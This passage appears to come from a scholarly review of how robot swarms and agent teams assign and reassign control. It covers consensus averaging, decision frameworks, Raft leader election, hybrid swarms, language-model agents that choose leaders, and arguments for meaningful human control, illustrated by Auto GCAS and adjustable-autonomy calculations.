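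The usual remedy is to add or rearrange links. Olfati-Saber and colleagues report that in a network of 1,000 members with ten neighbours each, rewiring some links at random can raise the algebraic connectivity to more than 1,500 times that of a regular network, where members are linked only to their nearest neighbours. Robots can do this only if some have a long enough radio range. The extra links must be spread around, because the whole group must use a small *ε* if a few members have very many neighbours.

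Members also have trouble knowing when they have finished. In the line of 30, two neighbours can hold almost the same number while the members at the two ends hold very different ones. *SyncSBC* (2026) describes the same difficulty in swarms that must all change behaviour together. If neighbours agree but have no common moment to act, different parts of the swarm end up with different decisions. The paper adds another layer of messages between neighbours, and a robot treats a decision as settled only once everyone around it agrees and no neighbour is still passing on an unfinished check. The swarm still needs no controller, but it has to wait for the extra messages.

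Defenders can answer that members don't need to agree on everything before they act. A drone that sees the person in the river can descend at once, and the others can learn of it later. Agreement is slow mainly for decisions that are useless unless all the members make them together. For those decisions, a controller with working links to every member is hard to beat.

### Guarantees for the whole group

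Even when a rule for one robot is easy to write, it is hard to predict what a hundred robots following it will do. Zhou and Hunt, who favour swarming as one mode among several, concede that the behaviour of swarms is harder to certify formally than that of centrally planned systems. *Distributed Stochastic Optimal Control for Pattern-Oriented Swarms* (2026) says that rule-based methods for swarms that hold a spatial pattern lack formal guarantees for several kinds of performance at once and often adapt badly when conditions differ from what their designers assumed.

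Averaging is a counterexample, since its group result follows from a short proof. *Compositional Design, Implementation, and Verification of Swarms (Technical Report)* (2026) offers guarantees for more complicated work, using a warehouse as its example. Each machine keeps its own log of events and can keep working when its network connection drops. The designers write one protocol for the whole swarm and assign each machine a role in it. They aim for eventual fidelity, which means that once every event has reached every machine, all the machines agree on a history that the protocol allows. Until then, two machines may act on different histories, which is tolerable for a stock record but much less so for two drones heading for the same gap between buildings.

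### Decentralised in name

A single author also wrote that protocol for all the machines, and many systems that their designers call decentralised depend on something similar. *DMPT-Swarm* (2026) makes this criticism of earlier methods for steering robot swarms. In those methods, each robot computes its own movements, but the calculation needs the other robots' states and a target for the whole swarm, so the methods "remain fundamentally centralized". The paper's own method, which it calls fully decentralised, needs no messages between robots. Each robot decides how to steer, but the swarm still follows a path that a central planner worked out beforehand.

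A common clock is another such dependency. Smith's nodes share no memory, but they do share a clock for bidding deadlines and a language for messages. He notes that a late bid does little harm beyond a worse choice of contractor, so the protocol depends only weakly on the clock. The nodes don't have to get the time from one source either. *Fast Convergence Time Synchronization in Wireless Sensor Networks Based on Average Consensus* (2022) describes how sensors can build a common clock by averaging their own. If Smith's nodes had instead posted their tasks to one shared memory, whoever ran it could have hidden a task or changed a bid, and so decided who did the work.

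Even the averaging rule has a setting, the step size *ε*, that no member can choose from what it sees locally. A safe value depends on the largest number of neighbours that any member of the network has, and Fanti, Mangini and colleagues list this sensitivity to the step size as a drawback of the standard rule. An engineer usually picks the value before the mission. This doesn't give the engineer control during the flight, provided nobody can change the value from outside. If the manufacturer can send every drone a new *ε*, bidding rule or protocol during the mission, it can change what they all do next without giving them orders.

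## The case for letting the collective reassign its own control

Central control works better under some conditions and spread control under others, and those conditions can change mid-mission. In the two-drone model, switching between the two as the radio link changed performed better than using either one throughout. Supporters of the third position want the collective to make such switches itself during the mission.

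Barber, Goel and colleagues (2000), in *Sensible Agents*, compared groups of software agents with companies, which often reorganise when conditions change. They thought it unreasonable to expect one structure to always suit a changing situation. Their test case was naval radar. Radars on nearby ships interfere with each other if they use similar frequencies. A person with a rule-based program may need hours or days to find the best positions and frequencies for a group of ships, and the situation usually changes long before then.

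### A record of who decides

Agents can change who decides only if they can state who decides. In *Adaptive decision-making frameworks for dynamic multi-agent organizational change*, Martin and Barber (2006) write each assignment of control as a record (*D*, *G*, *C*), which they call a decision-making framework. *D* is the set of members who make the decisions, *G* is the set of goals they decide about, and *C* is the set of members bound to carry the decisions out. Deciding about a goal means breaking it into subgoals and giving these to members of *C*.

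Three drones, numbered 1 to 3, could use frameworks such as these:

| Arrangement | *D* | *G* | *C* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drone 1 works alone | 1 | Search the school | 1 |
| Drone 1 commands the others | 1 | Search the school, inspect the bridge | 1, 2, 3 |
| The drones decide together | 1, 2, 3 | Search the school, inspect the bridge | 1, 2, 3 |

Martin and Barber call drone 1 "locally autonomous" in the first row and a "master" in the second, where drones 2 and 3 are "command-driven". They call the third row "true consensus". Each goal has only one framework at a time, because otherwise nobody could tell whose decision counts. But a drone can be master for one goal and command-driven for another.

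In *Autonomy of Decision-Makers in Coalitions*, Barber and Martin use a thermostat to explain why they judge autonomy separately for each goal. A thermostat keeps a room within a range of temperatures without help, but it does not choose the range. People who disagree about whether the thermostat is autonomous have different goals in mind.

Barber and Martin list three ways to interfere with an agent: changing its surroundings, changing its beliefs, and telling it which goals to pursue. They measure autonomy only by the last, so the record leaves out the other two. An operator who approves drone flights from a preview appears in the record as the only decision-maker, regardless of what software prepared the preview.

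### How agents move to another framework

An agent that considers a change works out how desirable the new framework is:

desirability = feasibility × (benefit − cost).

The benefit is the performance improvement the agent expects. The cost covers the messages needed and a penalty for breaking the current commitment. Feasibility is 1 if the agent can reach everyone involved and 0 if it can't. With a benefit of 0.3 and a cost of 0.2, the desirability is 0.1, so the agent proposes the change. If the cost were 0.4, or the agent had no radio contact, it would keep its current framework.

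The agents then exchange proposals and counter-proposals, accept or reject them, and confirm the result. Any agent can leave a framework without the others' permission by telling them that it no longer takes part, although it alone bears the penalty. A command-driven agent therefore has no control over the goal but has some authority to reassign that control, which its master holds but cannot make permanent.

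### The radar experiments

Martin and Barber tested the idea on three simulated ships, each with a radar and an agent that set the radar's frequency. A fourth ship in the middle, such as a fishing boat, had a weaker radar that no agent controlled. The agents tried to keep total interference low.

The ships could use five frameworks. All three agents could act alone, all three could decide by consensus, or one could command the other two. In the two mixed frameworks, one agent acted alone while the other two worked as master and follower or by consensus. An agent acting alone needs one round of processing to change its frequency. A master needs two because its orders must reach the others, and a consensus group needs at least three to propose, vote and act.

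Situations differed in whether the radios worked, whether agents could sense the other ships' positions, whether interference ran both ways or only northwards, and how far apart the ships were (nine distances), giving 2 × 2 × 2 × 9 = 72 situations. Martin and Barber ran each of the five frameworks 200 times in each situation, for 72,000 runs in all. They repeated the experiment with up to eight agents. The table shows the share of situations in which each framework did best.

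| Framework | Three agents | Eight agents |
|---|---|---|
| Every agent alone | 44% | 31% |
| All by consensus | 13% | 21% |
| One master for all | 4% | 6% |
| Some under a master, the rest alone | 13% | 3% |
| Some by consensus, the rest under a master | not applicable | 4% |
| No clear winner | 26% | 36% |

No framework won in even half of the situations. Acting alone won most often with three agents, but the radios did not work in half of the 72 situations, so neither orders nor votes could get through. The exact shares apply only to this task. Martin and Barber point out that a poor method of negotiating would have made every shared framework look bad.

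In a second experiment, each of 20 scenarios consisted of 27 situations in a row, and the ships got new random frequencies at every change. In all 20 scenarios, agents that switched frameworks had less interference than agents that kept any one of the five. They also beat agents that switched at random, so switching by itself does not explain the gain.

These agents had a large advantage, however, because they chose each framework by looking up the results of the first experiment in a table, which gave them a tested answer for every situation they could meet. Martin's doctoral thesis reports similar results with a simple set of rules in place of the table. That reduces the advantage, but someone still has to know enough to write the rules. Each situation also lasted far longer than a change of framework took, so slow handovers could not cancel the gain, whereas they can in the two-drone model.

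Martin and Barber expect the result to carry over only if the situation changes during normal work, but slowly enough for the agents to respond, and the best framework differs between situations by a useful margin. If any of these conditions fails, a fixed framework may be the better choice.

### New occupants or a new structure

Martin and Barber distinguish two ways a collective can reassign control. In reconfiguration, the structure stays the same but different members fill its roles. Their example is STEAM, a system for teams of simulated attack helicopters. If the scout crashes before surveying its area, the team can give its role to another helicopter. In restructuring, the pattern of control changes, as when a drone that commanded two others starts deciding together with them.

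In the (*D*, *G*, *C*) record, reconfiguration changes only the names in the sets. When drone 2 replaces drone 1 in *D*, for example, *D* still has one member. Restructuring, which the radar agents do, can change how many members *D* has or which goals they decide together.

Reconfiguration can't help if the structure is wrong for the situation. A team that always replaces a lost commander still relies on a commander when the radios fail and nobody can hear orders. Restructuring can deal with this, but it requires members to agree on more, and they may have to do so while messages are unreliable.

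### Electing a leader

Martin and Barber accept imperfect agreement among the agents. If a confirmation message gets lost, the agents carry on and resolve any disagreement later. Two radar agents that both act as master cause some extra interference, which is tolerable. But if two members both control a shared list of who has been rescued, they may confirm contradictory entries. Computers that keep such records use leader election, in which members choose one of themselves as controller.

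*In Search of an Understandable Consensus Algorithm* (Ongaro and Ousterhout, 2014) describes Raft, a widely used consensus algorithm. Several computers keep copies of the same record. One of them, the leader, receives each new entry, sends it to the others, and treats it as settled once a majority has stored it. Raft divides time into numbered terms, and the computers elect the leader.

1. The leader sends regular messages to show that it is still running. A member that hears nothing for a randomly chosen time, for instance between 150 and 300 milliseconds, raises the term number by one, votes for itself and asks the others for their votes.
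2. Each member votes for at most one candidate in each term, normally the first to ask. It refuses any candidate whose copy of the record is less up to date than its own.
3. A candidate with votes from a majority leads for that term.
4. If nobody gets a majority, the candidates wait for new random times, and the first whose time runs out starts another term.
5. A leader that receives a message with a higher term number steps down.

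A quorum is the number of members who must agree before a decision binds the collective. In a group of five, Raft's quorum is three. Suppose the members are P, Q, R, S and T, and P leads in term 4. A cable fails, leaving P and Q on one side and R, S and T on the other. R's waiting time runs out first, so R starts term 5, votes for itself, gets the votes of S and T, and becomes leader.

P has received no message about this and still acts as leader of term 4. But only R can settle new entries, because P can store an entry on at most two machines, one short of the quorum. When the cable is repaired, P receives a message with the number 5 and steps down, and R's entries replace the ones that P never settled.

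Any two groups of three from five members must share at least one member, since 3 + 3 is more than 5. That member has only one vote in each term, so two candidates cannot both win the same term. The overlap also prevents two sides from settling on different entries for the same place in the record.

If P had been on the side with three members, it would have stayed in charge, and the two on the other side would have kept starting new terms without winning one. In the basic version of Raft, P then has to step down when the cable is repaired, because the other two have a higher term number. A minority can thus force the group to hold another election, though it cannot win if its copies are out of date.

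Raft sometimes stops working to preserve this safety. If five members split into groups of two, two and one, nobody can lead, and the record stops growing until enough of them reconnect. An even-sized group can't survive more losses than a group with one member fewer. Four members need a quorum of three, so they can lose only one and keep working, just as three members can. The quorum protects against broken links and members that stop responding, but not against someone who gains control of three of the five members, because Raft assumes that every member follows the procedure.

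In Martin and Barber's terms, Raft only reconfigures, because it always has one leader and elections only decide which member leads. Quorums are most useful where two controllers at once would do real damage. Drones photographing separate districts have little reason to stop work when they cannot assemble a majority.

### Robots that merge, split and replace their leader

IRIDIA, the Brussels swarm laboratory, has also built swarms with temporary controllers. In *Self-organizing Nervous Systems for Robot Swarms*, Zhu, Oguz and colleagues (2024) observe that engineers usually decide before deployment whether a group of robots is centralised or decentralised. They want the robots to change this themselves.

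Each robot starts as the "brain", or top controller, of a system containing only itself. It carries a map of the structure it should help to build and sometimes a mission goal. When two systems meet, one brain can accept recruitment and give up its position. In one illustration, a system of five robots joins a system of 20, and a single brain then coordinates all 25.

The robots form levels, and each one, including the brain, exchanges messages only with its neighbours in the structure. Sensor readings travel up the levels and instructions travel down. This allows the group to grow without overloading the brain's radio, although messages still have to pass through every level in between.

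Any robot can be replaced, even the brain. If the brain fails, the nearest robot takes over and continues with the same structure and goals. This is reconfiguration, as in Raft, but without a vote. The robots can also merge several systems into one, split one into several, and change how much the lower levels decide. For example, a robot ordered to move in one direction can steer round a small obstacle on its own and then go back to following its orders.

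Unlike Raft, this design allows several brains to work in the same area at once, each with its own robots. This is harmless as long as each group has a separate job. If the groups had to agree on one plan, they would first have to merge or find some other way to agree.

Zhu and colleagues tested the approach in five missions with real drones and small wheeled robots, including a choice between two options and a search-and-rescue task. The robots used no global positioning or remote control station. In simulation, the swarms had up to 250 robots. The missions with real robots are proofs of concept, so they are good evidence that robots can rearrange control in this way outside a simulator, but weaker evidence about how often a swarm should do it.

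### A swarm that counts events before it centralises

Kelly, Soorati and colleagues (2024), in *Trade-offs of Dynamic Control Structure in Human-swarm Systems*, quantify when robots should change their control structure. They simulated 25 robots in a 100-by-100-metre field. Events appear at random, mostly near the middle, and a robot completes one by observing it for 200 seconds, or two robots can do it in 100. The main measure is the time between an event appearing and a robot first observing it.

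In the decentralised version, each robot wanders until it sees or hears of an event and then heads for it. In the hierarchical version, the robots form trees:

- **Start.** A robot that has enough events within its sensing range stops and becomes the root, or leader, of a new tree.
- **Growth.** Wandering robots that come within radio range join as followers.
- **Recruitment.** Once a minute, the root takes the outermost robot that contributes least and sends it to a more useful place nearby.
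- **Release.** Robots that see no events for a while leave the tree, those furthest from the root first.

The hybrid version uses the same trees but adds a rule for when to start one. A robot that detects an event counts the events within its range. If the count reaches a threshold, the robot becomes the root of a tree. Otherwise it goes to the event on its own, as in the decentralised version. Control thus shifts robot by robot, depending on what each one detects. With the threshold at 3, about 12 of the 25 robots belonged to trees at any one time.

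| Version | Median wait | Median messages to the operator per second |
|---|---|---|
| Decentralised | 42.1 seconds | 9.9 |
| Hierarchical | 34.0 seconds | 4.5 |
| Hybrid | 26.4 seconds | 3.9 |

The message figure for the hybrid swarm applies to a threshold of 3. Trees send fewer messages because the root sums up what its followers see.

The hybrid swarm's median wait was 22% shorter than the hierarchical swarm's and 37% shorter than the decentralised swarm's. The paper's abstract instead gives the hybrid swarm a 19.2% advantage over a centralised one, but that figure is the hierarchical swarm's advantage over the decentralised one, since (42.1 − 34.0) / 42.1 = 0.192. The hybrid swarm's median number of messages to the operator was about 13% lower than the hierarchical swarm's and 61% lower than the decentralised swarm's, and neither figure matches the 23.1% cut given in the abstract.

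Kelly and colleagues attribute the result to the timing of the switch. The hierarchical robots formed trees after seeing only two events close together. These trees were often in poor places, and their roots did not move. The hybrid robots waited for better evidence and settled nearer the middle. Thresholds of 3 and 4 worked best. At 10, the robots seldom formed trees and behaved much like the decentralised swarm.

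The threshold may not explain the whole gain, because free robots also behave differently in the two versions. Those in the hierarchical swarm keep wandering at random, while those in the hybrid swarm go to the events they see. The results also vary a good deal between runs, and the paper gives the number of runs behind the waiting times as 10 in one place and 20 in another.

The events also stayed in the same part of the field, with about 95% of them inside a circle of 14-metre radius that covers 6% of the area. The swarm had to find this circle once and stay there, so the experiment mainly tests when to centralise and is weaker evidence about moving control back and forth. When Kelly and colleagues removed the step that releases robots from trees, the median wait rose only from 26.4 to 27.6 seconds. Without the root's recruitment step, it rose to 45.9 seconds, no better than the decentralised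 swarm. In this task, having a leader that kept moving its followers helped far more than being able to dissolve the tree.

### Language-model agents that choose a leader

Robots that run on language models can argue about who should lead. In *DynaHMRC* (2026), Yu, Xie and colleagues give each robot in a team its own language-model agent. The simulated teams combine up to four types of robot: a fixed arm, a wheeled robot with an arm, a wheeled robot without one, and a drone. They pack objects into a tray, sort coloured solids or make sandwiches, and must first find many of the items.

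Each robot describes its abilities, proposes a division of labour, and makes a short campaign speech. Then all of them vote. If two candidates tie for first, the robots see the counts and vote again, up to a set number of rounds. If they are still tied, a separate language model picks the leader. The winner's plan guides the team, but each robot still chooses its own next action. The robots discuss progress at regular intervals, and the leader revises the plan.

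The robots vote only once, before the work begins, so the leader stays in place for the whole task. *DynaHMRC* is therefore an example of a collective that assigns control to a member but does not reassign it during the task. The election procedure has no rule for what should happen if the leader drops out, although Yu and colleagues do test teams that lose a member partway through.

The vote is also weaker than Raft's, because a candidate needs only more votes than any other, not a majority. Two votes out of four can be enough. If two halves of a team lost contact with each other and voted again, each could elect a leader. In one version, the voters also all run on GPT-4o, so a unanimous vote may reflect a tendency of that model more than separate judgements.

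In teams with three types of robot, the GPT-4o version completed 80% of tasks. COHERENT, in which one language model gives every robot its orders, completed 53%. When the goal changed during the task, the figures were 74% and 36%. The comparison tests the whole design, in which each robot also chooses its own actions, so it does not show how much the election contributed.

### A leader nobody appointed

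Control can also move to one member without any procedure. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams*, gave teams of language-model agents a shared forum for posting and reading notes. The agents had no roles and no manager. Their prompt included an instruction to report successes and failures, but they could choose whether to read or post.

Leaders were rare in 707 runs with the model Qwen3.8-27B. Although 149 runs contained at least eight instructions addressed to a named teammate, one agent gave most of the instructions throughout in only five of the 707. All five runs had small teams working on the same task: finding the source of a groundwater contamination by guessing nine numbers, such as its position, size and concentration. Each agent could submit a guess only once every two minutes, so teams benefited from not repeating guesses.

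Wang and colleagues read one of the five runs in full, a run with five agents. After about 1.4 hours, agent 4 found a promising region. Eight minutes later, agent 2 posted its thanks, listed the settings that everyone should hold constant, and divided the rest of the search among the team. When two teammates disagreed about one direction, agent 2 announced a single test and what each possible result would mean, ran it, and closed that direction for everyone. Agent 2 wrote 31 of the run's 56 instructions to named teammates.

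The other agents quoted agent 2's posts as their plan and submitted the guesses it assigned. When agent 2 told agent 4 to hold back so that they wouldn't collide, agent 4 posted its agreement. In the log, agent 4's submissions fell from 9.1 to 4.0 per 20 minutes, and it spent about fifty minutes mostly waiting. The team's best score was 60.3 when agent 2 took charge, 67.9 at agent 2's last post, and 73.05 at the end of the run. The final score ranked fourth among ten teams of the same size on the task.

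Wang and colleagues acknowledge that a single run cannot show whether the leader helped. They also found that teams with an appointed manager did worse than teams without one on three tasks, but that arrangement was different because the manager's workers could not talk to each other.

Agent 2's rise is closer to an unplanned handover than a takeover. It looks a little like a takeover because the forum gave no agent control over another, but the teammates accepted agent 2's instructions in writing and could have gone back to their own experiments at any time.

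### Who controls the rule for reassigning?

One objection to the whole position is that a collective reassigning its own control still depends on a fixed rule, only one level up. Whoever wrote the rule for when control moves has decided who controls the collective. If the members can change that rule, a further rule must govern how they change it, and somebody wrote that one too. The table shows how the objection applies to each system.

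| System | What moves control | What the designers fixed | What the members can change |
|---|---|---|---|
| The radar agents of Martin and Barber | An agent expects to gain from another framework | The five frameworks, the table of past results, the penalties | The framework in use |
| Raft | Silence from the leader, then a majority vote | The terms, the range of waiting times, the majority rule | The leader and, with majority support, the list of voters |
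| The robots of Zhu and colleagues | A meeting of two systems, a lost brain, or a brain's decision to reorganise | The program, identical on every robot | The brain, the links, the number of systems |
| The swarm of Kelly and colleagues | The number of events in range reaches the threshold | The threshold | Which robots lead |
| The robots of Yu and colleagues | One election before the work begins | The voting procedure and the referee | The leader, once |
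| The agents of Wang and colleagues | Teammates follow someone's posts | The forum, its advice on posting, the model | Whom to follow, if anyone |

The objection is correct about the first five systems, because designers fixed the rule by which control moves and no member invented it. In the swarm, the designers set the threshold by hand, and Kelly and colleagues leave letting the robots choose it to future work. The swarm is like the thermostat, which controls the temperature but not the setting.

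It doesn't follow that the designers hold control during the work. Ongaro and Ousterhout wrote the rule that thousands of groups of computers might use, but they do not pick any group's leader and can't tell any group what to store next. A rule written beforehand also adds no delay to a decision, whereas a designer who had to approve each handover would be slow, like the coordinator in the two-drone model.

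A fixed rule can be wrong for conditions its author did not expect. Suppose designers build the two-drone model's 2-minute threshold for *p* = 0.4 into the drones, but then the flood worsens and each event loses 2 points a minute instead of 1. The coordinator answers in 1.5 minutes, so the drones still hand it control, and the pair earns 20 − 4 × 1.5 = 14 points. Acting alone, the drones would have averaged 16.

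A better rule would calculate the threshold from the rate of loss, *r*. The coordinator is then worth using if it answers within 5*p*/*r* minutes. In the flood, that limit is 1 minute, and the drones correctly act alone. But this rule still uses a fixed *p*, and *p* rises if the drones stop hearing each other's choices. They could estimate *p* from their own collisions, but the formula would still be fixed. Each step lets the collective adapt to more kinds of change, though some part of the rule always stays fixed.

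Raft shows that the fixed part doesn't have to leave the decision with an outsider. The members of a Raft cluster can change the list of who may vote if majorities of both the old and new lists accept the change. An administrator usually asks for the change, but the voters have to store it like any other entry. So they change the electorate by the same majority rule they already use. That rule is in the program, and the members can't vote to replace it.

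The leader in the contamination task is the hardest case for the objection, because nobody had written a rule about leaders. Agent 2 led only as long as its teammates followed. Designers still had some influence, since they chose the model that all five agents ran on and wrote the advice on posting. But such a leader emerged in fewer than one run in a hundred, so designers who want control to move reliably have to write a procedure for it.

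As with the step size in the averaging rule, it matters most in practice whether anyone can change the procedure for reassigning control while the collective is working. If nobody can, the members are stuck with its mistakes until the mission ends. But any person or program able to change it has more authority over the collective than any leader the members elect. Supporters of self-reassignment can accept a person in that position, and object only to a person having to approve every handover.

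## The case for leaving the last word with people

The fourth position lets control pass to a planner, a swarm or an elected leader, provided people keep the authority to reassign it. In *Human-Centered Human-AI Collaboration (HCHAC)*, Gao, Xu and colleagues (2025) hold that advanced AI agents may adjust their working goals but should not have final decision-making authority. They argue that human operators should set the fundamental goals and make the critical decisions.

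Having the last word can mean different things. Gao and colleagues reproduce a scale with ten levels of automation. At level 5, the computer carries out its suggestion only if a person approves. At level 6, it gives the person a limited time to veto and goes ahead if there is no veto. If the operator has fainted, the computer acts at level 6 but not at level 5. People who want humans to have the final say may therefore disagree about what should happen when the human doesn't respond, and those are the hardest cases for their position.

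### Responsibility, legitimacy and correction of error

One argument for leaving the last word with people is that somebody should be answerable for what a collective does. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) discusses this for autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human intervention. If such a weapon kills civilians, its programmers may have relied on commanders to use it only where it was safe, and the commanders may have trusted it to tell civilians from soldiers. Each side can then plausibly deny blame, a problem known as a responsibility gap. Having a person decide when the weapon may act alone is supposed to close that gap.

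Legitimacy concerns who has the right to decide. If two flooded districts need the same drones, a planning program can compute which choice gives the shortest average wait, but somebody first has to settle whether the average matters most or whether the worst-hit district goes first. Residents have more reason to accept the answer from an official who has legal authority and whom they can question or remove than from a program. Some critics of autonomous weapons go further and think it is wrong to let a machine, however advanced, decide whether a person lives or dies.

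The person nearest the controls doesn't always have the most legitimate claim to decide, though. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven expect a self-driving car to follow the traffic rules that public authorities set, not one driver's reading of them.

People can also catch errors that software cannot detect. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe an image classifier that learned to tell photographs of wolves from those of huskies without a mistake. It relied on snow, which was in the background of most of the wolf photographs. It would have labelled a husky in the snow a wolf, an error that anyone who knew dogs could have corrected.

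The value of this correction depends on both the reviewer and the software. Suppose the software gets 5% of its decisions wrong, and a reviewer catches four out of five of these errors but also overturns 2% of the correct decisions. The final error rate is 1% + 1.9% = 2.9%, so the reviewer helps. If the software gets only 1% of its decisions wrong, the same reviewer leaves an error rate of 0.2% + 1.98%, or about 2.2%, which is more than twice the software's own. This reviewer does harm when the software's error rate is below about 2.4%.

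This calculation counts against having a person check every decision, but much less against having a person decide only who should have control, because that person can leave good software alone and step in when its record gets worse. The arguments from responsibility and legitimacy do not depend on error rates.

Some experimental evidence also favours leaving the final decision to a person. *An Occupational Safety and Health Perspective on Human in Control and AI* reports that Kaber and Endsley compared ten levels of automation and found that performance was best at low to intermediate levels. In one of the best arrangements, people and machine shared the monitoring, the planning and the choice of options, and the person made the final decision. The levels describe how people and a machine divide a task, so the finding may not apply to one person overseeing many agents.

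### What meaningful human control requires

The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from the political debate on autonomous weapons. The principle is that people, not computers, should ultimately remain in control of decisions about lethal force and so be morally responsible for them. Many states and scholars accepted it before anyone had a detailed theory of what it meant. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven argue that a system must meet two conditions to be under meaningful human control.

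**Tracking.** The system must respond to the human moral reasons that matter in the circumstances and to the facts that bear on them. It must do so in situations that did not arise as well as in the one that did. If a commander has reason not to strike where there are children, the system must be able to notice children and must hold back when they are present. The wolf classifier fails this kind of test despite its perfect score, because it responds to snow.

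**Tracing** requires that at least one person involved in designing or using the system be able to understand its capabilities and possible effects. They must also be able to understand that others may justifiably hold them to account for it. The idea comes from cases such as drunk driving, where the driver may be incapable of acting responsibly at the moment of the crash but is responsible for having chosen to drink before driving.

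The tracing condition requires one person to have both knowledge and accountability. In the weapon example, the programmers know the weapon's limits but don't feel responsible for its use, while the commanders accept responsibility but overestimate what it can do. No one meets both requirements, so the weapon is outside meaningful human control even though nobody intended to misuse it.

A person's presence is therefore not enough. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven give the example of an operator who pushes a button by reflex when a light comes on. This operator formally has the last word on every action but lacks the information and alternatives needed to use it.

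The account also does not require anyone to approve each action. Critics such as Peter Asaro want a human operator to make a decision shortly before every attack, while Roorda thinks commanders keep sufficient control if they follow NATO's targeting procedures before launch. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven agree with Roorda that a person can be in control from a distance and in advance, but doubt that existing procedures ensure it. A commander would have to judge how accurate the weapon is, whether it can obey the laws of war in that place, whether an enemy could tamper with it, and whether anyone could switch it off quickly.

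Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven regard human control as necessary for good conduct but accept that it is not sufficient. On their account, a commander who knowingly uses an indiscriminate weapon for an unlawful attack still has meaningful control over it, because the weapon serves the commander's reasons and the blame clearly falls on the commander.

### When the person cannot act in time

The main objection to leaving the last word with people is that they can be too slow, tired or absent to use it. Fighter pilots sometimes fly an undamaged aircraft into the ground because they fainted under heavy acceleration, lost their sense of direction or fixed their attention on a target. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) takes control when a crash is imminent, pulls the aircraft up and returns control to the pilot.

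The US Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL) developed the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) with Lockheed Martin. AFRL's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits it with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since it entered service on the F-16 in September 2014. Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* gives 12 aircraft and 13 pilots. Thuloweit's *Testers at Edwards meet with Auto GCAS survivor* reports that the survivors include a trainee from an allied country who lost consciousness in an F-16. Air & Space Forces Magazine describes two F-16 pilots who became disoriented and died in crashes in November and December 2014, when the Air Force had only begun to install the system.

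AFRL also states that three quarters of F-16 fatalities come from this type of crash and that the system can prevent 98% of them. These figures come from the organisations that built the system. A count of saves also leaves out any occasions when the system took control from a pilot who did not need help. The designers tried to keep such occasions rare. AFRL says the software compares the aircraft's projected path with a digital terrain map and begins the recovery at the last instant, when an alert pilot would normally have pulled up already. One of the design rules set out by Air Combat Command, the Air Force's fighter command, is that the system should activate only when necessary to prevent a collision.

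Auto GCAS conflicts with a simple reading of the human-led position. Gao and colleagues write that human operators should retain ultimate authority in emergencies, but a pilot who has fainted can't exercise it. Defenders can reply that people decided earlier, when the Air Force chose the conditions under which the system takes control, and that the Air Force can still change those conditions or remove the system. This reply works if an institution can have the last word and give it in advance. It won't satisfy anyone who thinks the person at the controls must always be able to overrule the machine.

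Ground collisions are also an unusually easy case for machine control. Almost every pilot wants to avoid one, software can predict it from position, speed and terrain, and waiting until the last instant usually does no harm. A drone that has to choose which of two stranded families to reach first has none of these advantages. So the record of Auto GCAS is good evidence for giving machines narrow authority under conditions that people set beforehand, but weak evidence for giving them broader authority.

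### Adaptable and adaptive systems

Human factors researchers distinguish systems by who shifts control. In an adaptable system, the person does, for instance by switching an autopilot on or off. In an adaptive system, such as Auto GCAS, the machine does, in response to the surroundings, the task or the person's condition.

*Should Steering Settings be Changed by the Driver or by the Vehicle Itself?* compares both approaches in a driving simulator. In one version of the car, the driver pressed a button to change how strongly the steering responded, and in the other, the car changed it automatically according to its position on the road. The experiment also tested two fixed settings. The stronger one took more effort and led to worse lane-keeping on straight stretches, while the weaker one did worse in curves, so the driver or the car had to change the setting along the way.

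People who want humans to have the last word naturally prefer adaptable systems, in which the person chooses when to shift control. Making that choice is extra work that tends to come when the person is already busy, a standard criticism according to *Mixed Initiative Systems for Human-Swarm Interaction* (2018). *EEG-based performance-driven adaptive automated hazard alerting system in security surveillance support* (2022) cites a finding that the adaptable approach improves overall performance only to a limited extent.

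Adaptive systems avoid the extra work but have to infer what the person needs. *Adaptive automation* describes how a car can hand back some of the driving to re-engage a driver it measures as inattentive, or take some over if the driver is overloaded. Both responses depend on reading the driver correctly. According to *Operator state monitoring and the next generation of adaptive automation*, a credible measurement does not by itself identify a person's mental state, predict harm or justify stepping in, and each of these claims needs its own evidence.

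*Mixed Initiative Systems for Human-Swarm Interaction* describes a compromise in which the machine shifts control under special conditions, such as a hard time limit, and the person does so otherwise. This fits the human-led position if people choose those conditions. Aviation uses a similar arrangement to avoid collisions between aircraft. By default, pilots defer to the collision avoidance system in a split-second emergency, but they can override it, and policies specify when they should, for example when the other aircraft's pilot has clearly overridden theirs.

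### Ask, wait, then act

In most work, the harm from waiting for a person grows gradually, with no single deadline. Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe (2011), in *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World*, study how long software should wait in such cases. They define a transfer-of-control strategy as a planned sequence of handovers, which can also include steps that allow more time for a decision. In the strategy H(5)A, for example, the agent asks the human, waits up to five minutes for an answer, and decides for itself if none comes.

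Suppose that the person's decision is worth *q*ₕ, the agent's own decision is worth *q*ₐ, and every minute of waiting costs *c*. Replies arrive at random at a rate of *λ* a minute, so the average reply takes 1/*λ* minutes. During a very short time Δ, the chance of a reply is *λ*Δ. Waiting through that time gains *λ*Δ(*q*ₕ − *q*ₐ) on average and costs *c*Δ, so it pays while

*λ*(*q*ₕ − *q*ₐ) > *c*.

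Let *q*ₕ = 10, *q*ₐ = 6 and *c* = 1. With *λ* = 0.5, the left side is 2 and waiting pays. With *λ* = 0.2 it is 0.8, and the agent should decide at once. The break-even rate is 0.25, or an average reply time of four minutes. A strategy that waits up to *T* minutes and then acts is worth

*q*ₐ + (*q*ₕ − *q*ₐ − *c*/*λ*) × (1 − exp(−*λT*)),

which gives these values:

| Reply rate *λ* | Average reply time | Act at once | Ask, wait up to 5 minutes, act | Wait as long as it takes |
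|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 minutes | 6 | 7.84 | 8 |
| 0.25 | 4 minutes | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| 0.2 | 5 minutes | 6 | 5.37 | 5 |

The five-minute limit is never the best choice in the table. If waiting is worthwhile now, it will be just as worthwhile a minute later, because neither the loss from waiting another minute nor the chance of a reply has changed. Scerri and colleagues prove more generally that if the losses from waiting don't accelerate and the chance of a reply stays constant, an agent that has handed over a decision should never take it back.

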